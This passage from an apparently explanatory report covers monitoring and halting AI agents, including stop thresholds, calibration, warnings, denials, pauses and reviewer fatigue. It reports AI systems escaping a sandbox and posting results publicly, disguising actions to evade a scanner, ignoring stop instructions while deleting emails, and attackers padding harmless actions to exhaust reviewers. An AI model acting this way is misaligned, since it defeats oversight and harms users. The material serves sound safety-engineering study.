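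The paper's condition for a useful intervention has the same form as the threshold above. The agent's failure rate must exceed *d*/(*r* + *d*), where *d* is the share of otherwise successful tasks that the intervention ruins and *r* is the share of failing tasks it rescues. In a 50-task pilot on household tasks, *r* was about 12% and *d* about 56%, so the intervention would help only if the agent failed more than 82% of the time. The agent failed about 89% of the time, and the full test showed a gain of 2.8 percentage points. The estimate of *d* is rough because so few pilot runs succeeded.

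### Losses that are hard to price

Nobody knows exactly what a data leak will cost. If the loss in the example could be anything from $10,000 to $10 million, the threshold for discarding the run ranges from 20% down to 0.025%. At 0.8% precision, the pause is worthwhile across that whole range, and the discard is worthwhile only if the loss exceeds about $310,000. So the operator only has to judge whether a leak would cost more than that, which is much easier than estimating its exact cost.

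Many designers choose a threshold directly instead of estimating the loss, as with PrefixGuard's limit on false alarms and ProbGuard's minimum chance of staying safe. Such a threshold still implies how large the preventable loss must be relative to the loss from a wrong stop. A ProbGuard user who sets the minimum at 0.9 stops the agent when the chance of a violation exceeds 10%, which makes sense only if the preventable loss is at least nine times the loss from a wrong stop.

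The household-agent test by Wang and colleagues shows what each setting gave up when ProbGuard ended the run at a flag.

| Minimum chance of staying safe | Unsafe runs | Completed runs |
|---|---|---|
| No monitor | 40.6% | 59.4% |
| 0.3 | 29.2% | 49.0% |
| 0.5 | 21.4% | 41.1% |
| 0.7 | 5.2% | 20.3% |
| 0.9 | 2.6% | 10.4% |

Raising the minimum from 0.5 to 0.7 prevented about 16 unsafe runs per 100 and lost about 21 completed ones. This is worthwhile if an unsafe run is at least 1.3 times as bad as an unfinished task. Raising it further to 0.9 prevented fewer than 3 more unsafe runs and lost 10 more completed ones, so an unsafe run would have to be about 3.8 times as bad to justify the change. An operator may find it easier to choose between rows of such a table than to assign a dollar value to harm such as a kitchen fire.

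### Limited reviewers and many flags at once

The formula assumes that a reviewer is always free to check each flag. Teinemaa and colleagues list this as a limitation of their own model, which considers each case in isolation and ignores staff workload. If an operator had 100,000 runs a day and one in 1,000 was harmful, a monitor with SafetyDrift's error rates would raise about 11,900 flags a day. At ten minutes each, the reviews would take about 250 people working eight-hour days.

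With only 25 reviewers, most paused agents would wait in a queue, and a pause that kept users waiting overnight would cost far more than $20. The operator would do better to raise the threshold until there are few enough flags that the staff can review them all. Reviewers should start with the flags that have the highest *prL* per minute of review, which may not be those with the highest risk scores. The remaining runs should continue, because at 0.8% precision discarding them would cost more than it saved.

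Flags can also share a cause. A software update might make a thousand agents run an unfamiliar but harmless command within an hour, or an attacker might plant the same instruction in a document that all of them read. A reviewer who checks twenty of the thousand learns a lot about the rest, so the operator should revise *p* for the whole group after the first few reviews. Stopping all thousand at once may also cost much more than stopping them at separate times if, for example, they handle a company's customer service.

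### Calibration

The formula works only if *p* is a realistic probability, and a monitor's score may not be one. A monitor is well *calibrated* if harm follows in 10% of the cases it scores at 10%, in 30% of the cases it scores at 30%, and so on. The standard measure of calibration is *expected calibration error*. To calculate it, researchers group the scores into ranges, compare the average score in each range with how often harm followed, and average the gaps, giving more weight to ranges with more scores.

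A monitor can rank runs almost perfectly and still give poor probabilities. For agents built on GLM-4.7, the monitor that Vasudev and colleagues trained had an AUROC of 0.966 but a calibration error of 35.5 percentage points. They then applied *temperature scaling*, which divides the logarithm of the predicted odds by a constant fitted on separate data. The constant was 8.81, which turns a prediction of 99.9% into 69%. This cut the error to 15.0 points without changing the ranking. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) found a similar mismatch in models that screen text for harmful content, where two of the strongest classifiers gave less reliable probabilities.

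A 15-point error in a monitor's forecast may be tolerable if the threshold for stopping a run is 50%, but not if it is 2.4%. *Act or Escalate?* (DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, 2026) proves that a constant bias in a score is equivalent to a shift in the threshold. If a monitor overstates every risk by 5 points, even a run with no risk scores 5%, so an operator who discards runs above 2.4% will discard every run. If it understates every risk by 5 points, runs with a true risk of up to 7.4% will continue. At that level, the expected saving from a stop is about three times its expected cost.

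DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju also measured such biases in eight language models that had to choose between acting on their own prediction and deferring to a person. The models overestimated their accuracy in 66% of 304 combinations of model and test condition, so they would tend to act when they should have deferred. GPT-5-mini's average estimate of its accuracy, 80%, was close to the actual 78%, but under particular conditions its estimates ranged from 38 points too low to 27 points too high.

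If harmful runs are rarer in real use than in the test set, a monitor calibrated on the test set will also overstate the risk in real use, for the same reason that its precision falls. The operator can correct for this by multiplying the predicted odds by the odds of harm in real use and dividing by the odds of harm in the test set.

A well-calibrated monitor also has to separate risky runs from safe ones, because a monitor that gave every run the average risk would be perfectly calibrated but useless. *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (Shaikh, 2026) derives a limit on the loss from poor calibration or poor separation, for a model that can hand a question to a stronger one. The same reasoning applies to stopping an agent. A wrong probability matters only when it puts a run on the wrong side of the threshold, and for a run close to the threshold, halting and continuing have about the same expected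 cost. In the discard example, each percentage point of average error in *p* can therefore cost at most $820 per decision.

Teinemaa and colleagues did not need calibrated probabilities because they picked the threshold that would have cost least on past cases. This method requires only that the scores rank cases roughly correctly. But each of their data sets had more than 31,000 cases, at least 12% of which ended badly. An operator with a few dozen known examples of misbehavior could not find a threshold as low as 2.4% this way.

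### Stopping now or waiting a step

When a forecast is doubtful, an operator can let the agent take one more step before deciding whether to halt it. The monitor then has more evidence, but a later halt may prevent less of the harm.

Suppose 1,000 runs each have a 4% forecast, so 40 would cause harm, and that the loss is still $100,000 and the cost of a wrong discard is still $2,000. Suppose also that the next step will look suspicious in 90% of the harmful runs and 10% of the harmless ones, and that *r* falls from 0.8 to 0.7 during that step.

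| | Harm not prevented | Harmless runs discarded | Average cost per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never stop | $4,000,000 | $0 | $4,000 |
| Stop all now | $800,000 | $1,920,000 | $2,720 |
| Wait, then stop the suspicious runs | $1,480,000 | $192,000 | $1,672 |

The forecast is above the 2.4% threshold, so stopping now is better than never stopping. Waiting is better still if *r* stays above about 0.41 after the step, because it avoids stopping 864 harmless runs. If the next step sends the email, *r* falls to zero and waiting is no better than never stopping, so the operator should stop the run now.

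In general, the operator compares the cost of stopping now with the average cost of the best choice after the next step:

stop now: *p*(1 − *r*)*L* + (1 − *p*)*C*

wait one step: the average of the smaller of *p′L* and *p′*(1 − *r′*)*L* + (1 − *p′*)*C*

Here *p′* and *r′* are the values after the step, and the average covers everything the step might reveal. A fuller version also allows for waiting again.

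Waiting can help only if the new evidence could change the decision. If the operator could pause a run for $20 instead of discarding it for $2,000, the risk would still be 0.46% even if the next step looked innocent, well above the threshold for a pause. The operator would pause the run either way, so pausing at once is better.

Shaikh simulated this choice for the model that can hand questions to a stronger one. With a rule that accounted for the value of waiting, the model handed over 40% of the questions and got 96.0% right, compared with 68% and 93.4% under a rule that ignored it, and used less computing. Under the better rule, the model handed over a question partway through its work only when the estimated chance of success had fallen to between 2% and 8%, but at the last step it did so whenever the chance was below 75%. It could wait this long because each step used little computing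 and did no damage. For an agent, the moment before an irreversible action resembles that last step, so the operator should halt the agent on much weaker evidence there than earlier in the run.

Tests on real records also give some support to waiting. *Fire Now, Fire Later* (Fahrenkrog-Petersen, Tax and colleagues, 2019) tested alarms that went off only after the risk score had stayed above the threshold for several events in a row. On records of loan applications and traffic fines, allowing such a delay almost never raised costs and sometimes cut them by 20% or more. In most settings it made no difference, often because the best delay was zero. A delay filters out brief jumps in the score, which would be useful with probes whose readings change sharply from one token to the next.

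Losses in office procedures often build up gradually. A benefits office that discovers an overpayment in the third month can still prevent overpayments in later months. But an agent can go from fully stoppable to unstoppable in a single tool call, so any delay has to end before such a call.

The same risk can therefore call for different decisions. Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, point out that a simple question to the user may be enough to recover one run, while another with the same chance of failure cannot be recovered. A 1% forecast may be a good reason to pause an agent that is about to send an email, but a 5% forecast is no reason to pause one that has already sent it. SafetyDrift's points of no return do not settle whether to pause, because they mark where *p* is high, not where *r* is low.

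### How long better evidence takes

Statisticians study a related problem called *quickest change detection*. *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (2026) describes a stream of observations that changes character at an unknown time, and a detector that has to report the change as fast as possible while rarely raising a false alarm. No detector can reduce the delay below certain limits, but a method called CUSUM comes close to them when false alarms are very rare.

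CUSUM keeps a running total that never drops below zero. Each observation adds to the total if it is more typical of the changed state and subtracts from it if it is more typical of the normal one. The detector raises an alarm when the total reaches a limit. In the example above, each suspicious step adds 2.2 and each innocent step subtracts 2.2. To keep false alarms to at most about one per 100 harmless steps, the limit has to be 4.6, which takes three suspicious steps in a row to reach from zero. For one per 10,000, the limit is 9.2, which takes five.

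A delay of two extra steps is worth a hundredfold drop in false alarms if the signs of trouble appear early enough. SafetyDrift's mean lead time was only 3.7 steps. If the signs began about that far ahead of the violation, the stricter detector would usually react after it. The calculation also assumes that steps are independent, but an agent's steps seldom are.

*Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (2026) applies CUSUM to agents and learns what is normal from successful runs alone, which helps where examples of misbehavior are scarce. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026) compared monitors that watched language models solve math problems, and found that some caught more of the incorrect solutions than others, but much later. If the error were an irreversible action, some of those extra catches would have come too late to prevent it.

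### When the loss could be catastrophic

As *L* grows, the threshold falls toward zero. If a $2,000 run could cause a $10 billion disaster and stopping it would prevent 80% of the loss, a halt is worthwhile when the chance of disaster is above one in 4 million. A forecast that is wrong 99.99% of the time would still be far more reliable than it needs to be. This is the case for halting on weak evidence, along with the risk that waiting for better evidence could mean waiting until the disaster is unavoidable.

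The objection is that the same reasoning would halt every run, flagged or not, because no operator can show that an ordinary run has less than a one-in-4-million chance of disaster. The monitor would then make no difference. Teinemaa and colleagues found that, even at ordinary stakes, the cheapest policy was to raise an alarm in every case when the loss was much larger than the cost of intervening. That may be sensible for sending reminder letters, but an agent halted on every run would be useless.

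One answer is to use the operator's own record to set an upper limit on *p*. If each run had a one-in-a-million chance of disaster, an operator with 10 million runs a year would expect ten disasters annually. If 50 million runs have passed without one, the average risk is probably below 6 in 100 million. At that risk, discarding an ordinary run would prevent at most $480 of expected loss, too little to justify losing $2,000. A flag that multiplied the odds of disaster by 17, as the StepShield judge's flags do for ordinary misbehavior, would raise that maximum to about $8,200. The operator would then discard flagged runs and let the others continue.

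This answer has gaps because a new model or tool starts without a record, and nobody has measured how much a flag raises the odds of a disaster that has never happened. The $480 would also still justify pausing every run at $20 per pause.

The operator can close that last gap by limiting *L* to the damage the agent can do. An agent that can reach one mailbox and one customer database cannot cause a $10 billion loss. If the worst it could do is $5 million of damage, and the record contains no loss of that size, the same risk is worth about 24 cents per run, too little to justify even a pause. The operator has to base the limit on the agent's permissions, not on optimistic assumptions about how it will use them. *C* needs the same scrutiny, since stopping an agent halfway through repairing a hospital's network could itself be a disaster.

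A simpler fix is to ignore any probability of disaster below some minimum, but this is safe only if the operator applies the minimum to the combined risk of all the runs, not to each run separately. If the minimum were one in a million for each run, 10 million runs a year just below it would still produce nearly ten disasters a year on average.

Sometimes none of these limits apply, because the agent has enough access to cause a disaster and no track record suggesting that it won't. The formula then gives the same answer for every run, before the agent has taken a step. The operator doesn't need a forecast to decide that it should remove the access or require approval for each dangerous action.

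## Warning, blocking, pausing or ending the run

In the previous section's cost example, a weak forecast justified a $20 pause but not a $2,000 discard. Operators have other options, which differ in how much a false flag costs, how much harm a correct flag prevents and what state they leave the work in.

| Response | Cost of a false flag | What a correct flag prevents | State of the work |
|---|---|---|---|
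| Log more | Computing and perhaps a reviewer's time | Nothing in this run, unless someone reads the log in time | Untouched |
| Warn the agent | Extra steps, sometimes a worse result | Mistakes the agent is willing to correct | Continues, perhaps on a new plan |
| Deny one action | A retry, or a task the agent cannot finish | That action, but not other routes to the same result | Intact up to the denied action |
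| Reduce permissions | Delay at any step that needs the lost permission | Any harm that requires that permission | Continues, with some steps on hold |
| Pause for a person | The reviewer's time and the wait | Whatever the reviewer recognizes as harmful | Frozen, able to resume |
| End the run | The unfinished work | Everything the agent had yet to do | Abandoned, possibly halfway through a change |

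A forecast flag comes before the agent proposes the harmful action, so the operator can't deny that action yet. If a monitor flags the customer-feedback run at the database search, the operator can warn the agent, take away its email tool, pause it or end the run. The operator can deny the email only once the agent proposes it, and by then can judge the email itself.

### Logging and warning

The monitor that OpenAI described in March 2026 for its internal coding agents could only log and alert. It graded each run within 30 minutes of completion and alerted safety and security staff to possible problems, as AI News reported. A false flag takes some of an investigator's time. A correct flag comes too late to stop a leaked email, but it can lead the operator to change the agent's permissions before the next run. Reading every run also takes computing. OpenAI said its expanded monitoring uses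 about 20% as much computing as the activity it monitors, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*.

A warning can change a run while it is still going. In Claude Code's auto mode, a probe scans the results that tools return, and if a web page or file seems to contain hostile instructions, the probe adds a warning before the agent reads it. Anthropic also uses warnings when an agent delegates part of its task to a second agent. If a check flags the second agent's work, the first agent still receives the report, with a security warning at the top, so a false flag doesn't destroy the work.

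Wang, Poskitt and colleagues compared warnings with halts when they tested ProbGuard on household tasks. When the estimated chance of staying safe fell below 0.9, ProbGuard either ended the run or added an alert to the agent's prompt. The agent could ignore the alert, which gave the safety rule at stake, the current state, and the risky transition with its probability.

| Response below 0.9 | Unsafe runs | Completed runs | Neither |
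|---|---|---|---|
| No monitor | 40.6% | 59.4% | 0% |
| Warn the agent | 14.1% | 47.7% | 38.2% |
| End the run | 2.6% | 10.4% | 87.0% |

Warnings cut unsafe behavior by 65% and kept 80% of baseline task completion. Halts cut unsafe behavior by 94% but kept only 18% of baseline completion. The last column is based on the assumption that no run counted as both unsafe and completed, which fits the baseline figures.

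Halting below 0.5 had more unsafe runs (21.4%) and fewer completed runs (41.1%) than the warning. Halting below 0.7 was safer than the warning, with 5.2% of runs unsafe, but only 20.3% were completed. It makes sense to choose that halt over the warning if an unsafe run is at least 3.1 times as bad as an unfinished task. A kitchen fire would easily be that bad, but a broken plate might not be.

This is one experiment with one small model, GPT-4o-mini, and the agent had no reason to resist the warning. A hijacked agent, or one pursuing its own goal, might ignore it. Warnings can also make cooperative agents perform worse. In tests by Zhao and colleagues, forecasts that agents could ignore made two of four models follow the safety rules less often. The warnings that Vasudev and colleagues tested sometimes ruined tasks that would have succeeded. An operator should therefore test a warning on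 its own agents before assuming it is harmless.

### Denying one action in Claude Code

In auto mode, a classifier reviews most shell commands and network requests before they run and can block those that look dangerous. In one case adapted from Anthropic's incident log, a user asked an agent to clean up old branches (parallel versions of a code project), and the agent prepared to delete branches on the shared server. Auto mode would block this because the request was vague, the deletion was irreversible and the user may have meant only the local copies.

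The agent receives the denial as the result of its tool call, with a reason and an instruction to find a safer path without trying to get around the block. According to Anthropic's current documentation, in most sessions the reason is only the name of the rule the action matched, such as "Data Exfiltration". The session continues, and the user can approve the blocked action from a list. The user can also clear many blocks by telling the agent to go ahead, but the message must name the specific danger, such as which branch the agent may overwrite. The approval normally covers one action.

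Anthropic calls false positives "survivable" because a false denial usually leads to just one retry, after which the agent often finds another way to do the job. If each false denial ended the session, auto mode's false positive rate of 0.4% per action would end more than half of sessions with 200 checked actions, as calculated in the section on precision. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that about 10% of sessions at Gusto, a company that uses Claude Code, include a denial. Some of those denials are presumably correct, but ending a tenth of Gusto's sessions would still be very disruptive.

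Anthropic also limits how often the classifier can deny actions before a person gets involved. In the original March 2026 design, three denials in a row or twenty in a session stopped the agent and brought in the user. If the run was unattended, Claude Code ended it. Anthropic's documentation now describes a milder rule with the same limits, which users cannot change. In an attended session, reaching a limit pauses auto mode, and Claude Code goes back to asking the user to approve actions. Auto mode resumes once the user approves the action in question. In an unattended run, Claude Code refuses the action but lets the agent keep working.

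If false denials were independent, an agent would reach the limit of three in a row in only about one in 80,000 sessions of 200 checked actions. But an agent with a legitimate goal may retry something similar, which the classifier may deny for the same reason. If half of all retries failed this way, a quarter of false denials would grow into a series of three, and about 18% of 200-action sessions would reach the limit. Very long runs could also reach the limit of twenty, because an agent would collect that many false denials in about 5,000 checked actions on average. Anthropic says that repeated blocks usually mean the classifier lacks information about the user's systems. If so, ending unattended runs would mostly have destroyed legitimate work.

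The new rule also removes a safeguard, since Anthropic had described the limits as a backstop against an agent that keeps pushing toward something the user wouldn't want. An unattended agent can now keep trying, and the classifier missed 17% of real overreaching actions in Anthropic's test. If each attempt had an independent 17% chance of getting through, the chance of at least one success would be 43% in three attempts and 84% in ten. Those figures are probably too high, because similar attempts would often get the same verdict, but the chance of a miss still grows with the number of different attempts.

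*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, points out that agents are designed to look for another route after a denial, and that an agent can stay within its permissions and still exceed the scope of its task. The second route may be what the operator wants, such as sending the team a summary without the customer data, or it may lead to the same forbidden result by other means. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an internal model that was blocked by a scanner and disguised what it was doing to get past it. The model stated this purpose openly in its comments to the user and in its reasoning. After a denial, the monitor should therefore watch what the agent tries next more closely.

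### Reducing permissions

Removing a permission is a better response to a forecast than denying an action, because the operator doesn't need to know exactly what the agent will do. If the monitor flags the customer-feedback agent at the database search, the operator could let the agent keep reading and writing but require approval for anything it sends outside the company. If the flag is false and the agent never needs to send anything outside, the restriction doesn't interfere with its work. If the flag is correct, the restriction works even if the agent ignores warnings, provided it covers every way of sending data and not just the email tool.

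How often this interrupts the agent depends on the task. SafetyDrift raises most of its flags in communication and data-handling tasks, and nearly every communication task ends with a message, so the agent would have to stop for approval at the end of most flagged runs, including harmless ones. This is still better than stopping at the database search, because the agent has done all the other work and the reviewer sees the finished email instead of a guess about it. Claude Code's fallback after repeated denials is similar in that the agent loses automatic approval but keeps its work. Wang and colleagues did not test reduced permissions in ProbGuard, so their experiment cannot show whether this would have preserved more of the completed tasks than halting.

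### Pausing for a person

In July 2026, OpenAI described a monitor that can pause a run. The company had given a limited number of its staff access to a model that could work alone for very long periods, and the model sometimes acted outside its restrictions. In one case, it spent an hour finding a weakness in its *sandbox*, the closed environment meant to contain it, and then posted results to a public site although it had been told to share them only on Slack. OpenAI withdrew access and added several safeguards before restoring it.

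One of OpenAI's safeguards was a monitor that reads the whole run, because steps that each look acceptable can add up to something the user would not approve. If the monitor sees signs that the model is bypassing a restriction, it can pause the session and alert the user, who inspects the run and can let it continue if the alarm was false. This is close to a preemptive halt, although the monitor may also be reacting to violations that have already begun. OpenAI says that the first version was "deliberately conservative" and that it has since tuned the system to interrupt less. The announcement gives no figure for how often the pauses were wrong. The section on testing covers OpenAI's replay tests of these safeguards.

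A resumable pause preserves the agent's work, so the loss from a false flag is the reviewer's time and the delay to the run. That delay can be long because people already have too little time to supervise agents. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August the company's interactive agents worked six hours for every hour its employees worked. Even non-technical employees would need half their week to read everything their agents wrote. Commenting on the study, Hochstein (2026) notes in *Anthropic and the changing nature of work* that the agents spend more time waiting for people than working. Every false pause adds to that waiting. Resuming a run is also not always as simple as continuing from the next step, because a login may expire or a colleague may edit the same file during the pause.

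Besides approving or rejecting an action, a reviewer can sometimes change it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes an option in Amazon's Bedrock Agents that hands control to a person, who can change the details of an action before it runs. In the customer-feedback run, the reviewer could remove the raw data and send the summary. The pause would then prevent the leak without losing the task, whereas ending the run would lose it.

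### Whether people notice the danger

All of this depends on the reviewer recognizing the harm. To test that, Anthropic had a research vendor hire 1,053 professional testers for a coding study. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. The command never ran. Anthropic then compared the testers' decisions with auto mode's on the same commands.

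| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 (13.6%) |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 (89%) | 116 | 1,053 |

Testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's rate stayed flat. This looks like *approval fatigue*, in which people stop reading prompts closely because they have approved so many. But fatigue within the session can explain only the drop from 17% to 5%. Testers missed about 83% of the dangerous commands even early on, so fewer prompts per session would not by themselves make people good reviewers.

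The study has several limits. The testers worked in an artificial environment, not on their own projects, so they had less to lose from a bad command. They knew they were being evaluated, though not on what, and may reasonably have assumed that nothing in a test could do real damage. Each tester saw only one dangerous command. Testers who got through 50 prompts may also have been faster and less careful from the start, which would explain part of the decline. The comparison covers only dangerous commands, so it doesn't show how often testers or auto mode would have blocked harmless ones.

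Anthropic also had an interest in the result. It published the study in the announcement that made auto mode the default for most Claude Code plans and promoted it as a way to get more work done. Five months earlier, it had called auto mode "arguably a regression" for people who carefully approve every action, and it still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. Despite these limits, the gap between 13.6% and 89% is too large to dismiss. It shows that auto mode beats inattentive approval in a test, but not that it beats careful review of something that matters to the reviewer.

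Anthropic's evidence from real sessions has other weaknesses. Among sessions that its safety systems had already flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work, and a model graded the harm. Anthropic also notes that users approve 97% of permission prompts. That figure is weaker evidence than it seems, because most prompts are harmless. If one in 1,000 were dangerous, a perfect reviewer would still approve 99.9% of all prompts.

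An independent experiment found a much smaller gap between people and automated review. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people without software backgrounds supervised a simulated agent through 18 actions, 7 of which went beyond what the user had asked for. The published figures imply that people who approved each action blocked about 60% of the overreach and that automated review blocked about 54%. The groups averaged fewer than 40 people, so that difference could easily be chance. A third group set rules in advance, such as "never" or "ask" for spending money, and blocked only about 40%. Its members chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules and then approved most of the overreach when prompted.

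The two studies differ in many ways, including how common problems were. In Yan's experiment, more than a third of the actions deserved blocking, whereas Anthropic's testers saw one dangerous command in a whole session. People may look more carefully when problems are common. If so, the low precision of forecast flags does harm beyond the needless pauses, because reviewers who find that nearly every pause was a false alarm may stop looking for real problems.

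Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulated a reviewer who is sent too many actions. The reviewer catches every dangerous action up to a certain capacity, then becomes 2 percentage points less reliable with each further review, down to a minimum of 20%. With a capacity of 25 reviews, sending all 125 test actions to the reviewer let 57% of the dangerous ones through. Sending only the riskiest 64% let 42% through, including dangerous actions that were never reviewed. Attackers could exploit this by surrounding a harmful action with harmless ones. If 50 harmless actions came first and the monitor sent 88% of them for review, the reviewer would be 19 reviews past capacity and would miss the harmful action about 40% of the time.

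Turan chose the shape of the decline rather than measuring it in real people, so the numbers only illustrate the mechanism. Assuming that a fresh reviewer catches everything is also generous, since Anthropic's testers caught only about 17% early in a session. In the previous section's example, a catch rate of 13.6% would raise the precision needed to justify a $20 pause from 0.025% to about 0.18%. Pausing would still be worthwhile at 0.8% precision, but it would save about $87,000 per 1,000 flags instead of $640,000, and false pauses would still cost nearly $20,000.

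### What a reviewer needs to see

Users miss some dangers because the approval prompt doesn't reveal them. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyzed 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of those, the user had turned on automatic approval. In 31, the prompt did not show what the command would do to the files. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it authorizes whatever code the script contains.

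A pause based on a forecast is harder to judge, because the agent may not have proposed anything harmful yet. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) warns that an action may not contain all the information needed to judge it. In the customer-feedback run, a reviewer who sees only the database search will approve it, since the task requires that search. To assess the forecast, the reviewer also needs to know what data the agent has read, what it plans to do next and which later step would be irreversible. *Let the Agent Do It?* similarly recommends that permission prompts show whether an action can be undone.

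People seem to engage more with plans than with single commands. Anthropic reports that users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents but only 3% of individual permission requests. They may reject plans because the work would be poor rather than unsafe, so this doesn't prove they would notice a leak. Still, an operator could make a pause more useful by having the agent list its remaining steps and asking the reviewer to approve or change them.

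The agent's account may sway the reviewer, though. In Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts' judgment calls* (2026), 50 professional analysts worked with an agent that favored a randomly assigned option, and they chose that option 86% of the time. Each choice had more than one reasonable answer, so the analysts might have resisted a harmful suggestion more often. Still, a reviewer who reads only the agent's explanation of a paused run is not checking it very independently. The reviewer should read the record of tool calls and the monitor's reason for the flag before the agent's explanation.

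The user who started the run knows the most about its purpose but also wants it finished. *Let the Agent Do It?* found that repeated approvals may reflect fatigue and delivery pressure rather than trust. For high-stakes runs, an operator can send the paused run to a reviewer who has no deadline for the task, although that reviewer will need longer to understand it.

### Ending the run

Ending a run stops further attempts without relying on the agent to cooperate or on a reviewer to notice the danger. The surrounding software has to end the run, because telling the agent to stop may not work. Yan cites a safety researcher who had instructed her agent to confirm before acting. It began deleting messages from her real inbox anyway, and kept going when she told it to stop.

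A false flag does the most harm when it ends the run, and even a correct one can leave the rest of the work in a bad state. A household agent that halts while a stove is lit leaves it on, and a coding agent that halts in the middle of a database update may leave half the records in the old format. Emails the agent has already queued may still go out. Wang and colleagues suggest alternatives for the stove, such as having the agent pause its second task and return to the kitchen, or switching the stove off remotely.

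An operator who wants to end runs safely therefore has to prepare for it. The software can save the agent's work at intervals during the run, then cancel queued messages and reverse unfinished changes before it shuts the agent down. A false halt would then waste only the work done since the last save. In the earlier example, cutting that loss from $2,000 to $200 would lower the threshold for ending a run from about 2.4% to 0.25%, so a flag with 0.8% precision would be enough to justify ending it.

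## Feedback loops between flags, reviews and training

A flag stops a run, and it often also determines which runs people review. Their findings may then determine where they look next, how engineers retrain the monitor, or even how they train the agent. This is a *feedback loop*, a cycle in which what a system flags determines what it later learns from. Researchers worked out the mathematics of such loops for police patrols, and much of it also applies to agents.

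### Two districts and one officer

Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, modeled a police force with one officer and two districts, A and B. The force's crime records are balls in an urn, red for district A and black for district B. Each day has three steps:

1. The force draws a ball at random, notes its color and puts it back.
2. The officer patrols the district of that color.
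3. If the officer finds a crime, the force adds another ball of the same color.

Patrols therefore depend on past discoveries, and the officer can discover crimes only on patrol. The model assumes that the officer's chance of finding a crime equals the district's true crime rate, which is generous to the police.

If the urn holds *a* red balls and *b* black ones, and the crime rates are *λ*ₐ and *λ*ᵦ, the chance that the next new ball is red is:

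*aλ*ₐ / (*aλ*ₐ + *bλ*ᵦ)

When the two rates are equal, they cancel and leave *a*/(*a* + *b*). New records then follow the proportions of the old ones, and the force never learns that the districts are alike. If the urn starts with one ball of each color, every long-run split of patrols is equally likely, so there is a 50% chance that one district ends up with more than three-quarters of them. If it starts with 60 red balls and 40 black ones, the split usually ends up between 50–50 and 70–30, with an average of 60–40. An officer who chose districts by tossing a coin would soon find that the rates were the same.

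If the crime rate is 10% in district A and 11% in district B, B should get 52.4% of the patrols, but Ensign and colleagues prove that it eventually gets all of them. Each black ball leads to new black balls slightly faster than each red ball leads to red ones, and the advantage compounds.

Starting from 50 balls of each color, however, district B would need trillions of patrols on average to reach a 90% share. Over any realistic period, chance and the starting records would matter more than the one-point difference. The process was much faster in a simulation based on Oakland. There, one area's estimated rate of drug crime was about 31% higher than the other's, and the urn lost 1% of its balls each day. Within 1,000 simulated days, nearly all patrols went to the area with the higher rate, which should have received 56.7% of them.

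Reports from residents soften the effect because they arrive wherever the officer happens to be. The long-run result depends on how much weight they have in the records. For crime rates of 10% and 11%, the paper's formula gives these shares:

| Weight of resident reports | Patrols sent to district B |
|---|---|
| None | 100% |
| 10% | 62.4% |
| 50% | 53.6% |
| 100% | 52.4% (the correct share) |

Even a small weight prevents the runaway result, and at equal weight the remaining error is about one percentage point. But the formula assumes that residents of both districts report crime at its true rate, whether or not police are present. In the paper's simulations of PredPol's actual algorithm, the forecasts remained unstable even with many resident reports.

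Ensign and colleagues remove the remaining error by discarding a larger share of the officer's discoveries from districts the officer visits more often. Suppose both districts have a crime rate of 10%, and 900 of 1,000 patrols go to A. The officer finds 90 crimes in A and 10 in B. The force discards 90% of the records from A and 10% of those from B, which leaves nine from each. With this correction, the proportions in the urn converge on the true ratio of crime rates. To waste less data, the force could instead keep every record and give less weight to those from the heavily patrolled district.

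The method requires access only to the records that go into the forecasting software, not to the software itself. When Ensign and colleagues applied it to PredPol's algorithm in 300 simulated years, the forecasts still varied a lot but centered on the correct ratio. The method can't fix biased discoveries, for example if officers search more aggressively in one district than in the other.

### Oakland and Los Angeles

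The Oakland data came from an earlier simulation in Lum and Isaac's *To predict and serve?* (2016). They gave PredPol's published algorithm the city's 2010 drug-crime records and had it forecast where drug crime would occur in 2011. West Oakland and the area around International Boulevard had about 200 times as many recorded drug arrests as other areas, according to Oakland North's *Critics say a predictive policing system could amplify racial bias in Oakland* (2016). The algorithm would have targeted Black people at about twice the rate of white people, as Science News' *Data-driven crime prediction fails to erase human bias* reported, although survey data suggested that people of different races used drugs at similar rates. When Lum and Isaac simulated the additional crimes that patrols would discover, the algorithm kept selecting the same neighborhoods for patrol.

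PredPol replied that it did not forecast drug crime, because police can enforce drug laws selectively, according to Mic's *(Exclusive) Crime-prediction tool PredPol amplifies racially biased policing, study shows*. This defense is reasonable but limited. Drug offenses seldom have a victim who calls the police, so the records mostly show where officers looked. Car owners usually report thefts themselves, which puts vehicle theft closer to the bottom of the table above. The simulation shows what the algorithm does with records that depend on patrols, but it is weaker evidence of how Los Angeles used it.

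In *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?* (2018), Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler answered with arrest records from the Los Angeles experiments, in which police patrolled areas chosen either by the software or by human crime analysts. The racial and ethnic shares of arrests did not differ significantly between the two methods.

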